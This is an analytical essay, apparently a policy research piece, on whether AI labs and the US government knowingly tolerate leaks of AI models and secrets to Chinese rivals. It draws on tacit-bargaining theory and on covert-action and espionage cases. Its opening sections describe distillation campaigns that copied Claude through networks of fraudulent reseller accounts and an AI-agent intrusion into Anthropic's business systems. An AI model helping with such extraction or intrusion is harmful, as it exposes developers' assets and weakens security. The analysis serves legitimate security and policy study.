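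Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed disclosure. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so the companies bought it through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic traced some of the accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

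After the discovery, Anthropic named the three companies and tightened its checks on the kinds of account they had exploited most often. It also gave technical indicators of the campaigns to other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. This is strong evidence against purposeful tolerance, because a company that wanted Chinese developers to have its model's abilities would be unlikely to help competitors shut them out. The copying was not suspiciously selective either, since the NSA, CISA and FBI reported that Chinese companies had distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which come from four competing American developers. The most likely cause of a gap shared by all four is that they all sell model answers to customers they don't know.

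But the leak continued. According to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, months after its disclosure. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Just Security reports that when Anthropic bans accounts, others replace them within hours.

A lab could reduce the flow much further by selling only to customers whose identity it had checked thoroughly, but it would lose many honest customers too. Anthropic has said it wants countermeasures that do not make its service worse for legitimate customers, which limits what it will do. The labs are resisting this leakage, but they also accept it. They know that rivals are taking something valuable, and they keep the service open because closing it would lose them too much business.

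Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and says this let it see the whole process, up to the launch of MiniMax's model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic did not say how soon it closed the accounts, or how much of this it pieced together later. If it let the campaign run in order to watch, it knowingly allowed a leak so that it could learn how the copying worked. That would not be purposeful tolerance, which requires that the owner want the rival to gain.

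In the advisory, the agencies recommend that labs subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is worth less. A lab that followed this advice would knowingly leave a rival's accounts open, and from outside it would look as if the lab were tolerating the leak. Proof that a lab knew of a channel and deliberately left it open would therefore not be enough to show that it accepted the leak. An investigator would also have to know what the lab was sending through the channel.

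### The intrusion at Anthropic in 2026

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in sales, personnel and IT software from outside companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of business systems, but said they had not reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations.

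Slack messages can contain algorithmic secrets, such as an engineer's remark about why an experiment failed, even if they seem minor beside model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an unnamed Trump administration official told the *Washington Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese were potentially not far behind. That is a fair inference about what China could do.

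Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off the access the same day. It also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. The two companies still disagree about how serious the intrusion was, and each has an interest in its version, because Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. But Cathedral was testing under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's security and report them, and a company that wanted to stay ignorant would not run such a programme. Whether the gap was due to negligence or ignorance depends on how easily a careful customer could have found the flaws in the suppliers' software, which neither company has named.

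The evidence so far on weights and internal documents fits a mixture of negligence and accepted risk. The labs cannot avoid some of their exposure until the necessary chips exist, but they could fix some of it immediately. Nobody has shown that a lab knows of an ongoing theft of its weights, so it would be too strong to call this accepted leakage.

### What the US government has done

American officials have known about distillation for nearly two years. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had copied OpenAI's models. The government's response has been uneven.

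The US government has been firmest with people it can arrest. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose conviction Toner described, for sharing stolen AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) gives the background to the indictment. In October 2026 the authorities arrested a Saudi national, who has pleaded not guilty to bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. The companies behind the distillation campaigns are much harder to prosecute. Just Security suggests that charges of unauthorised access might apply to the use of fraudulent accounts, but the United States would struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone who stays in China.

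The government has other ways to penalise those companies, but it has been slow to use them. In April 2026 the White House issued a memo on distillation, promising to share intelligence with the labs, help them work together and "explore a range of measures" against the offenders. The State Department also sent Beijing a formal protest. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) compared this response with the ineffective steps Washington took during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren thought the worst omission was export controls on chips, and noted that President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping about two weeks later, a meeting that a quarrel over chips could have upset.

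The clearest case of restraint concerns the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with goods, software or technology. In 2025 a committee drawn from several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies as risks to national security. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-June 2026 the administration had still not added them, because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) attributes the story to Reuters, which cited two people familiar with the matter. A think-tank researcher quoted in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (Qi, 2026) said the Commerce Department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a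 decade.

This is the best evidence that any part of the US government has knowingly let a rival go unpunished. But the freeze covered every company, including a memory-chip maker with no reported part in distillation, so it looks like a decision about trade. China could retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs, a risk Just Security takes seriously even though it argues for sanctions. Listing DeepSeek might not have stopped the copying either. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.AI, on the list in January 2025, and the agencies named it as a distiller in September 2026.

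Other government actions count against the idea that it wanted to help China. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for every customer. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The order responded to a possible security problem, not directly to distillation, but a government happy to see these abilities spread abroad could easily have found an excuse not to act. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly named six Chinese companies and told American labs how to hinder them.

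The government's conduct therefore fits accepted leakage. The government knows about distillation and objects to it, but so far it has not been willing to accept the diplomatic and commercial harm its stronger remedies would cause. It tolerates China's gain to keep trade relations calm, and there is no sign that anyone in Washington wants that gain for its own sake. If there were a perfect defence against distillation with no such drawbacks, the agencies that wrote the advisory would surely recommend it.

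The administration has also shown that it can let China have American technology openly. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers and began judging each application separately. Because that decision was public, critics can dispute its wisdom without first having to infer that the government made it.

### What evidence of purpose would look like

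The most convincing evidence of purpose would be a document or witness showing that somebody had refused an affordable repair *because* a rival would benefit from the gap. Other serious evidence would include an instruction not to investigate intruders from one country, a habit of closing every leak except those that served one rival, or gaps that matched a plan for what the rival should learn. If methods for making models safer kept leaking from a lab that successfully guarded everything else, somebody might have chosen to let them out. An investigator would still have to rule out the more ordinary explanation that safety researchers talk more freely about their work.

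None of this has appeared in public. How reassuring that is depends on how likely such a secret would be to leak. OpenAI's breach allows a rough estimate. The whole staff heard about it in April 2023, and the public found out about 15 months later, when two people spoke anonymously to the *New York Times*. If 400 people knew, that is one disclosure in about 500 person-years, or a 0.2% chance per person per year. At that rate, 30 people would have about an 84% chance of keeping a secret for three years.

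People would probably be much more willing to expose a deliberate gift to China than an ordinary break-in. If each person who knew of the gift had a 5% chance of exposing it each year, a group of 30 would have only about a 1% chance of staying silent for three years, while a group of three would have a 63% chance. The lack of whistleblowers is therefore fairly good evidence against a policy that many people understood, but weak evidence against a private decision by two or three executives.

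A decision of that kind would leave few traces, because it would consist mostly of not doing things. An executive could turn down the same request for security money every year and falsely tell the security team that the budget was too small. The rival, like everyone else, would see only a lab that spent too little on security.

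## Tacit bargaining and what it would require of a leak

A rival that thinks a lab is merely careless will take what it can and feel no need to give anything in return. A tolerated leak is one side of a bargain only if the rival behaves differently because of it and the lab or its government expects this, even though neither side mentions the subject. Schelling (1957), in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, called this tacit bargaining, in which the two sides can communicate only partly or not at all, so each has to judge the other by its actions. The article became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

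### Agreement without talking

Schelling began with people who want the same thing. Two people have to meet in New York on a given day, but nobody has told them where or when, and they can't contact each other. Guessing where the other would like to go doesn't help, because the other is making the same guess about them. Each has to choose a place where they think the other will expect them to go. When Schelling tried this on people in New Haven, Connecticut, an absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

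He called such an outcome a focal point. It has to stand out, and it usually has to be the only one of its kind. A couple who lose each other in a department store, for example, can't count on meeting at the lost-and-found desk if the store has several.

Focal points also work when interests conflict. In another of his puzzles, two commanders each want as much land as possible, but their troops will fight unless both choose the same boundary. Fourteen of the 22 people who played one commander drew the line exactly along a river on the map, as did 14 of the 23 who played the other. Among those who ignored the river, only one of 56 possible pairings matched. A commander might have preferred a line further forward, but could not propose one without talking.

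Schelling used the same idea to explain limits in war. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe could recognise a rule of "no gas", while "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. In Korea the two sides kept to a limit of no atomic weapons, and he doubted they could have settled on a maximum size for them. The United States gave the French in Indochina equipment but no troops. He concluded that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives neither side a reason to stop at one point rather than the next. A negotiator who retreats from 60% to 50% can hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep conceding.

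Schelling soon extended the argument from fighting wars to building weapons. When he wrote *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), the superpowers had not tested nuclear weapons for some time, although they had signed no agreement. Each side would probably have resumed testing if the other had, and Schelling thought this expectation served much of the purpose of a treaty. One side could propose a measure by adopting it, and keep it up for as long as the other did something comparable.

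Informal restraint needs more clarity than a treaty. Parties to a treaty can follow its text even if they misunderstand each other's motives. Without a text, the other side has to work out from conduct alone what is being offered and what would count as a fair return. Schelling thought it was too much to expect a huge defence bureaucracy to send such a message clearly to a suspicious enemy, but he thought it worth trying. He developed these ideas with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Michael Krepon's tribute to them, *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), quotes their hope that each side could be reassured that the other would match its restraint.

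The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke later studied how well tacit bargaining works when the two sides misperceive each other. For *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987), they simulated an arms race in which a state does not know whether its rival will match every cut, answer with a smaller one, or keep building regardless. They also built a bias into the simulation. They remarked in a note that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining "almost impossible" and a smaller one would be historically naive, which leaves little room for error. The publisher of their later book, *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), describes tacit bargaining as especially relevant to maintaining treaties. A treaty sets out what both sides are trying to maintain, but no treaty covers leaks of AI technology.

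Their article also cites a proposal that shows how conspicuous an opening offer can be. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that the United States send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, bury half its Minuteman silos under 20 metres of earth and put half its strategic bombers in storage. The United States would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and make its own cuts permanent if the Soviets did.

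### Five conditions

Taken together, these works imply that a silent bargain over leaks would need five things:

1. **Visible conduct.** The rival can tell whether the leak is open, and the owner can tell whether the rival is doing its part.
2. **A shared reading.** Both sides understand the open leak as an offer.
3. **A line that stands out.** Both can tell what the rival may take and what it may not.
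4. **A return.** Each side gives the other something it values, and would stop if the other stopped.
5. **A future worth protecting.** Each expects to gain more from continued restraint than from breaking it now.

A tacit bargain differs from a coincidence because each side requires something in return. Two neighbours may both leave their gates unlocked because locks are expensive. This suits them both, but they have an understanding only if each would lock their own gate on finding the other's locked.

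The hardest requirement to meet is probably that both sides interpret the leak the same way. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists four sources of uncertainty between rivals: deliberate deception, poor intelligence, trouble interpreting what the other side does, and trouble controlling one's own side. All four apply to leaks. For example, Washington might want to leave a leak open, but a private lab might close it for commercial reasons, and Beijing would have no way of knowing that Washington hadn't ordered it.

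### Spy satellites

The superpowers' acceptance of spy satellites is the best precedent for rivals silently letting each other collect secrets. In 1960, the year the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Schelling wrote that the two sides "may (or may not)" develop a tradition of leaving each other's reconnaissance satellites alone. They did, and later put it in writing. Baker (2003) points out in *Tolerance of International Espionage* that several arms control agreements allow each party to check on the others by technical means. The 1972 treaty on missile defences forbade the superpowers to interfere with such monitoring.

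This case meets most of the conditions. Each side could track the other's satellites and would have known if one of its own had been destroyed by the other. A satellite in orbit is different in kind from a plane in a country's airspace. Both countries had satellites, so each could tolerate the other's in return, and both expected the rivalry to last. Their shared understanding of what the satellites were for was less secure. Schelling warned that a satellite that seemed to provide friendly warning one year might look like an aid to surprise attack the next.

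The first years of this tolerance are weak evidence of a bargain, because neither side yet had a dependable way to destroy a satellite. The evidence is stronger for later years, when both sides could have attacked satellites but left them alone.

Satellite photographs also differ greatly from what an AI lab might leak. A rival that copies a model's weights has the model itself, while a photograph of a missile silo only provides information about the missile. Each superpower could accept being photographed because the pictures made a surprise attack harder without giving the other side any weapons.

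### Does tolerated espionage help states cooperate?

Baker made a broader claim about human spies, whom he treated separately from satellites. He argued that international law neither endorses nor prohibits espionage, and that states benefit from this. A state considering an arms treaty worries that the others will cheat. Inspectors usually come on a schedule, so a cheat can prepare for them. India knew when satellites would pass overhead, so it was able to hide its preparations for a nuclear test in the late 1990s. Satellites also can't see inside buildings or reveal what a leader intends. Spies fill some of these gaps, so states can risk agreements they would otherwise refuse.

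Other scholars dispute the legal premise. Terry (2020) argues that peacetime espionage is usually clearly unlawful, and *Pragmatism and Principle* describes a field split between people who call it illegal, "not illegal" or neither. Even if Baker is right about the law, states may tolerate spying because a ban would be hard to enforce. Kapp (2007), in *Spying for Peace*, lists that difficulty first among five explanations for why states have not regulated it. If that is the main reason, the tolerance is closer to each state separately accepting what it can't easily prevent than to a bargain.

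Tolerating espionage in general also doesn't mean tolerating any particular spy. Most states make spying on them a crime, as Baker notes, and they arrest the spies they catch. Schelling's 1960 essay mentions something closer to a leak left open on purpose. He writes that ancient despots deliberately exchanged spies so that each court would receive authentic information about the other. But those spies were valuable for what they could report.

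Applied to AI, Baker's reasoning would favour tolerating a Chinese agent who found out how close an American lab was to automating its research, since Beijing might then be more willing to believe American assurances. It gives no reason to let the agent steal the model, because that would change the balance between the two countries, while spying to verify a treaty only helps each side know what the balance is.

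### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a tacit bargain depends on each side noticing what the other does. Two developers each have secrets leaking to the other, and in each period each decides whether to tolerate its own leaks or close them. The example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fearon notes that scholars, including Downs and Rocke in their book, have often used this game to model arms races.

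| | B tolerates | B closes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tolerates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A closes** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If the developers play only once, each does better by closing its leaks, whatever the other does. Repetition can change this through the shadow of the future, which *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) discusses. Suppose each developer tolerates its own leaks until it notices that the other has closed its leaks, and then closes its own for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.8 today.

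Tolerating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). A developer that secretly closes its leaks gets 5 per period until the other notices, which happens with probability *p* each period, and 1 per period after that. The value of closing, *V*, is therefore

*V* = 5 + δ[(1 − *p*)*V* + *p*/(1 − δ)].

Solving for *V* and comparing it with 3/(1 − δ) shows that tolerating is at least as good only if δ ≥ 1/(1 + *p*).

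If the other side always notices at once (*p* = 1), the bargain holds when the discount factor is at least 0.5. The minimum rises to 0.8 if the chance of noticing is 25% each period, and to about 0.91 if it is 10%. With a discount factor of 0.8, tolerating for ever is worth 15. Closing is worth 9 if the other side notices at once, 15 if the chance is 25%, and about 19 if it is 10%.

How quickly a rival would notice that a leak has been closed depends on what is leaking. A company that distils a model through fraudulent accounts knows within hours that the lab has banned the accounts. A spy service that relies on an engineer's careless conversation may take months to realise that the engineer has become careful. The rival can easily mistake the reason in both cases, because labs ban accounts and fix software all the time. Suppose that in one period out of ten the rival mistakes an ordinary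 repair for a breach of the bargain and closes its own leaks for good. With δ at 0.8, tolerating the leaks is then worth only about 12, so a developer with a 25% chance of being noticed does better by closing first. Less severe punishment would end fewer bargains by mistake, but it would also deter cheating less.

### When one side might win outright

In the example, the competition goes on indefinitely, but developers who think AI could give somebody a decisive and permanent advantage expect it to end. If there is a 20% chance each period that somebody wins and the bargain yields nothing more, a discount factor of 0.9 effectively becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is enough to sustain the bargain if closures are noticed at once, but not if the chance of noticing is 25%. If the chance of a decisive win is 50% per period, the effective discount factor is 0.45 and the bargain fails even if closures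 are noticed at once.

A possible win also makes cheating more tempting, because a developer that closes its leaks while still receiving its rival's is more likely to win. If this raises the payoff for closing alone from 5 to 10, the developers need a discount factor of about 0.78 even if they notice every closure immediately, so an effective discount factor of 0.72 is no longer enough.

This argument requires only that the developers believe a decisive win is possible. A developer who accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by about 2027 has less reason to keep a silent bargain than one who expects decades of ordinary competition. As the expected date approaches, even a bargain that has worked for years becomes less stable, because each side can see that the other has less to lose by breaking it.

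### Restraint when progress is hidden

The danger of a shared disaster can give rivals a reason for restraint even when the race is close. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model this with two AI firms. Each firm can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Racing" means advancing at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with safety research.

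Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single "effective" risk. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between that cutoff and a higher one, (1 − *g*)α, both pacing and racing can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, at least while both firms can see each other's progress.

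The firms may not see each other's progress, because a lab's best internal model can be well ahead of anything it has released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay before each firm learns what the other has built. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't undo by racing later. If the risk is low, pacing fails however short the delay is. If the risk is in the middle range, pacing works only if the delay is short enough, and if the risk is high, pacing can work however long the delay is. But with a delay, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of risk, so even high risk doesn't guarantee that the firms will pace themselves.

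In their formula, the permissible delay rises steeply with the risk. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The longest delay that permits pacing is then about 0.04 units of time at a risk of 0.55, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.87 at 0.95, where one unit is the time in which a racing firm's own progress multiplies its profits by about seven. Near the lower cutoff, firms therefore need to learn of each other's work almost immediately.

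Fudenberg and Koh's model shows the value of knowing early how far a rival has got. It does not show that leaks encourage restraint, because no technology passes between the firms. They suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as the nonprofit METR inside the lab. A lab that wants to encourage restraint can let an evaluator report what its newest AI model can do, whereas leaking the weights would also give rivals the model itself.

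### What a laggard could give in return

In the worked example, both developers had equally valuable secrets, but a leader gains much less from the leaks of a rival that is behind it. If mutual tolerance gave the leader only 0.5 per period, compared with 1 when both sides close their leaks, no amount of patience would make the bargain worthwhile for it. Chinese laboratories do have something to offer, as Toner's remarks about their innovation suggest, but American ones can read whatever the Chinese publish without giving anything in return.

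The laggard would therefore have to offer something else in return, such as mineral exports, military restraint or slower AI development. These are harder to recognise as concessions made in return. When both superpowers stopped nuclear tests, each could see that it was getting the same thing it gave. If American labs leaked models and China then sent fewer warships towards Taiwan, nobody could tell whether this was a fair return for the models or whether China had done it for other reasons.

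Slower development also has a timing problem. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower races until it catches up, and both firms pace only after that. A leader that waits therefore gives up its advantage first and depends on the follower's restraint afterwards. In one of their examples, a leader that holds back against a rival that never stops racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss is small, but it makes waiting a mistake unless the leader has good reason to expect restraint later. Whether a leak would make that restraint more likely depends on whether it slows the race or speeds it up.

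### Where the line could be

A rule that a rival may copy a model's outputs but not its weights comes closest to Schelling's idea of a focal point, because outputs and weights differ in kind and a rival knows which it has. But labs already sell outputs to customers and guard the weights as their main asset in the ordinary course of business, so even if both sides kept to the rule, that would not be evidence of a bargain. And if the insiders who spoke to Harris and Harris were right that states regularly steal weights, the rule is not being followed.

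"Old models but not new ones" is less simple than it sounds, because it leaves open how old a model must be. Six months and seven months differ only in degree, and the boundary moves whenever a lab releases a model. Distillers such as MiniMax have also shown no sign of leaving new models alone. A line between released and unreleased models would be clearer.

A lab might prefer to leak methods that make models safer and keep those that make them more capable, but many methods do both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, helps stop a model from giving dangerous answers and also makes it more useful to customers. A rival that received this method could reasonably conclude that the lab was leaking commercial secrets.

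The most conspicuous rule is no leakage at all, for the same reason that "no gas" was easier to agree on than "some gas". It is also the rule that American labs and officials defend in public, so a rival would need a strong reason to believe in an unspoken exception. A tacit understanding can survive public denials. Schelling thought that the superpowers might both avoid nuclear weapons in a limited war even while their officials rejected that limit. But each side would have known at once if the other had used a nuclear weapon.

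## Deniability and the problem of getting credit

A government that left a leak open on purpose would need to be able to deny doing so, and how convincing the denial must be depends on who hears it. Voters could punish the government, legislators could demand documents, and allies might stop sharing their own secrets with Washington. Third states such as Russia might look for the same security gap. The rival, however, has to see through the denial for the leak to be part of a bargain. A firm would also have to worry about customers, shareholders and prosecutors.

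The usual phrase, "plausible deniability", doesn't distinguish between these audiences. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, point out that some scholars use it to mean a state's ability to deny an act to other states, while others use it to mean a president's ability to deny having known about the act. The second can serve as a fallback for the first, so if a lab could no longer deny that it had left a gap open, its chief executive could still blame the security team.

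Cormac and Aldrich also distinguish whether people can tell who sponsored an act from whether the sponsor admits it. British officials made this distinction in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody would suspect the government, or at worst nobody could prove its part. An operation was "deniable" if people would probably suspect the government, and might have some evidence, but ministers thought they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. A leak so untraceable that nobody suspected the sponsor would be useless for bargaining, since the rival wouldn't suspect the sponsor either.

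Exposure would also do more damage than in most covert action, which usually harms an enemy. After the CIA's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82%, because the attempt made him look active. In *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, Duffield (2024) argues that covert action serves the stories of threat that matter to the audiences a state draws its power from. A secret attack on Cuba suited the American story about communism. Secretly letting China have frontier AI would contradict what Washington says about China, so a president could hardly expect to gain popularity if it came out.

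### What rivals can see

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson studied how enemies keep each other's secrets. His most striking case is the Korean War. According to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, Winter-Levy's (2019) review of the book, American intelligence concluded in late 1951 and early 1952 that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, with pilots flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. The Soviet Union hid this from the world, and the United States helped by saying nothing. Carson argues that both governments feared hawks at home would push them into a wider war. By hiding its role, Moscow also signaled to Washington that it wanted to keep the war limited, and Washington signaled the same by staying silent. In an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), he compared the adversary to a co-star who can see backstage while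 the public usually cannot.

Carson tested this explanation on 16 interventions in four wars. It correctly accounted for 12 of them, according to John Schuessler, a reviewer in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020). But Carson limits the explanation to wars that could plausibly spread, and says that secrecy in peacetime often has other causes. The explanation therefore does not cover an AI leak between countries at peace.

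In *Covert Communication* (2017), Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that states can use covert acts to convey their intentions to rivals. The rival judges how serious the sender is by the resources it commits and the risks it takes. In Angola in the 1970s, each superpower judged the other's commitment by changes in the amount of covert aid it sent. But the rival has to notice and understand the message. Cormac and Aldrich report that secret raids by British special forces in the mid-1960s failed to deter Indonesia because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor.

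These cases differ from a leak because identifying who acted also showed that the act was deliberate. Moscow denied that the pilots fighting over Korea were Soviet, but Soviet pilots could not have ended up there by accident, so once the Americans had worked out who they were, they also knew that Moscow had sent them. With a leak, everyone can usually tell whose technology it is, and the doubt is about whether anyone meant to let it go. Rivals' success in identifying who was behind a covert act is therefore weak evidence that they could recognise a deliberate leak.

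Intentions can be unclear even in covert war. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, asks how the target of a covert intervention knows that the intervention is a signal, when states have many other reasons for secrecy. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that states rely on conventions, such as calling their soldiers "volunteers", to show that others should treat an intervention as covert. AI labs and foreign intelligence services have no such convention for security left weak on purpose.

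The harm a leak does to a lab also doesn't show a rival that the leak was deliberate. The signals Carson and Yarhi-Milo describe are credible because they use up resources, risk escalation and expose leaders to trouble at home, and a less determined state would avoid all three. But a lab that leaks technology through carelessness loses as much, and risks the same scandal, as one that leaks it on purpose.

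### Why denials that few people believe can still help

A denial can be useful even if hardly anyone believes it, because governments often have to respond to what others admit but can choose to overlook what they suspect. In February 2018, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. According to Cormac and Aldrich, leaving the Russian role unacknowledged helped to defuse the crisis. Denial also has legal advantages. Winter-Levy cites the lawyer Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law.

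An ally that suspected Washington of letting China have a model could also accept carelessness as the official explanation, since an open accusation would commit the ally to acting on it. That explanation would work less well with legislators or prosecutors, who can compel testimony.

The rival would also have to keep quiet. China would have good reason to, because publicity would probably close the leak, but it would have the same reason if it thought it was simply stealing. So if Beijing said nothing, Washington could not tell whether Beijing had understood the offer or was just protecting a source.

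### The conflict between deniability and credit

To be deniable, a leak has to look like an accident, but it earns goodwill only if the rival thinks it was deliberate. Israel faced a similar choice in 2007, when it bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria without admitting it. The strike could warn Iran only if people did not believe Israel's denials. Israel could accept being disbelieved because it gained from a reputation for being willing to strike. But a government that had secretly helped its main rival would gain nothing at home from being found out.

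Some invented numbers show how sharp the conflict is. Suppose a rival starts with a 5% belief that an American lab is leaking on purpose, and otherwise puts any leak down to negligence. It thinks a lab that wants to leak has a 90% chance of producing a leak in a given year, and a negligent lab an 80% chance. By Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a belief, seeing a leak raises the rival's belief in purpose to

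(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 5.6%.

At today's security standards, a rival expects a negligent lab to leak anyway, so a leak is almost no evidence that the lab meant to share. The rival has good reason to think it got in without help. If security were good enough that even a negligent lab had only a 10% chance of leaking, the same leak would raise the rival's belief that the lab leaked deliberately to about 32%. Better general security would therefore make a deliberate leak easier to recognise.

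The rival doesn't have to be certain that the bargain is real before it responds. Suppose it would lose 10 by returning the favour, and a real bargain would be worth 40 to it. It should return the favour if it thinks the chance of a real bargain is above 25%, so 32% is enough and 5.6% is far too low.

Repeating the leak helps less than one might expect. If each leak were independent evidence of the weak kind, the rival would need to see 25 of them before it thought the lab was as likely to be leaking on purpose as through negligence. But the leaks are not independent, because a lab that was careless last year will probably be careless again. A long run of leaks may only convince the rival that the lab is hopeless at security.

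The owner's harder problem is that other people can do the same calculation. A congressional investigator who starts from the same 5% and sees the same suspicious leak also ends up at 32%. To earn credit and keep its deniability, the owner has to give the rival evidence that nobody else sees. Suppose everyone sees an ordinary leak, but only the rival notices something eight times as likely under deliberate weakness as under negligence. For example, a software update might shut out the rival's hackers, and the same gap might reopen the next day. The rival would then put the chance that the weakness is deliberate at 32%, while everyone else would still put it at 5.6%. The owner could therefore earn some credit and remain deniable, but the lab's own records would probably show that the gap had reopened, and an investigator could read them.

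A quiet word to the rival would be much clearer, but it would turn the leak into deliberate sharing.

An obviously deliberate leak might also be a trap. In October 1990 Iraqi intelligence reported that the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan was ready to supply designs for a bomb, and the Iraqi government feared a sting. An AI developer could similarly fear that a stolen model had been tampered with. Suppose the rival initially puts the chance of intentional sharing at 5%, a trap at 5% and negligence at 90%. It thinks sharing or a trap would each produce a leak 90% of the time, and negligence 10% of the time. After seeing a leak, it should put sharing at 25%, a trap at 25% and negligence at 50%. Making the leak more conspicuous raises the probabilities of sharing and a trap together.

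### The Khan network

Khan, a metallurgist, helped Pakistan build its bomb with centrifuge designs he had stolen from a European company. From about 1987 his network supplied nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. On 4 February 2004 he confessed on television and said he had acted on his own initiative. Pakistan's government said it had not known about the transfers.

Clary (2004), in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, weighed that account against the theory that the state was behind the exports, and found that the evidence didn't settle the question. The exports had gone on for some 15 years, sometimes on military cargo planes, so it was hard to believe that officials didn't know. But it was also hard to see why the state would have taken such a risk, since Libya paid only perhaps $50 million to $100 million and Pakistan's defence budget was nearly $3 billion a year.

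Outsiders still disagree about whether the Pakistani state was behind Khan's transfers. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Clary, in a later thesis, found no proof that the state knew of them and called Khan largely a free actor. Dawn also reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded in 2004 that the government had not directed the network. But ORF America's *The collective complicity for AQ Khan* calls the story of a rogue network a "useful fiction", citing financial flows, public notices and officials' recollections. Open's book review *The Paradoxical State* says that the Pakistani state arranged a swap of nuclear technology for North Korean missiles in 1994, while Khan made the later deals with North Korea and Libya himself. A mixed account like this is the most plausible, since several governments and army chiefs held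 power during those years and did not all want the same things.

Pakistan's denial succeeded even though it didn't convince everyone. President Musharraf pardoned Khan, and Clary advised Washington to keep working with Pakistan because it needed the country's help to fight terrorism and break up the network. According to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*, US intelligence had already tracked Khan for more than two decades while Washington made little attempt to stop him.

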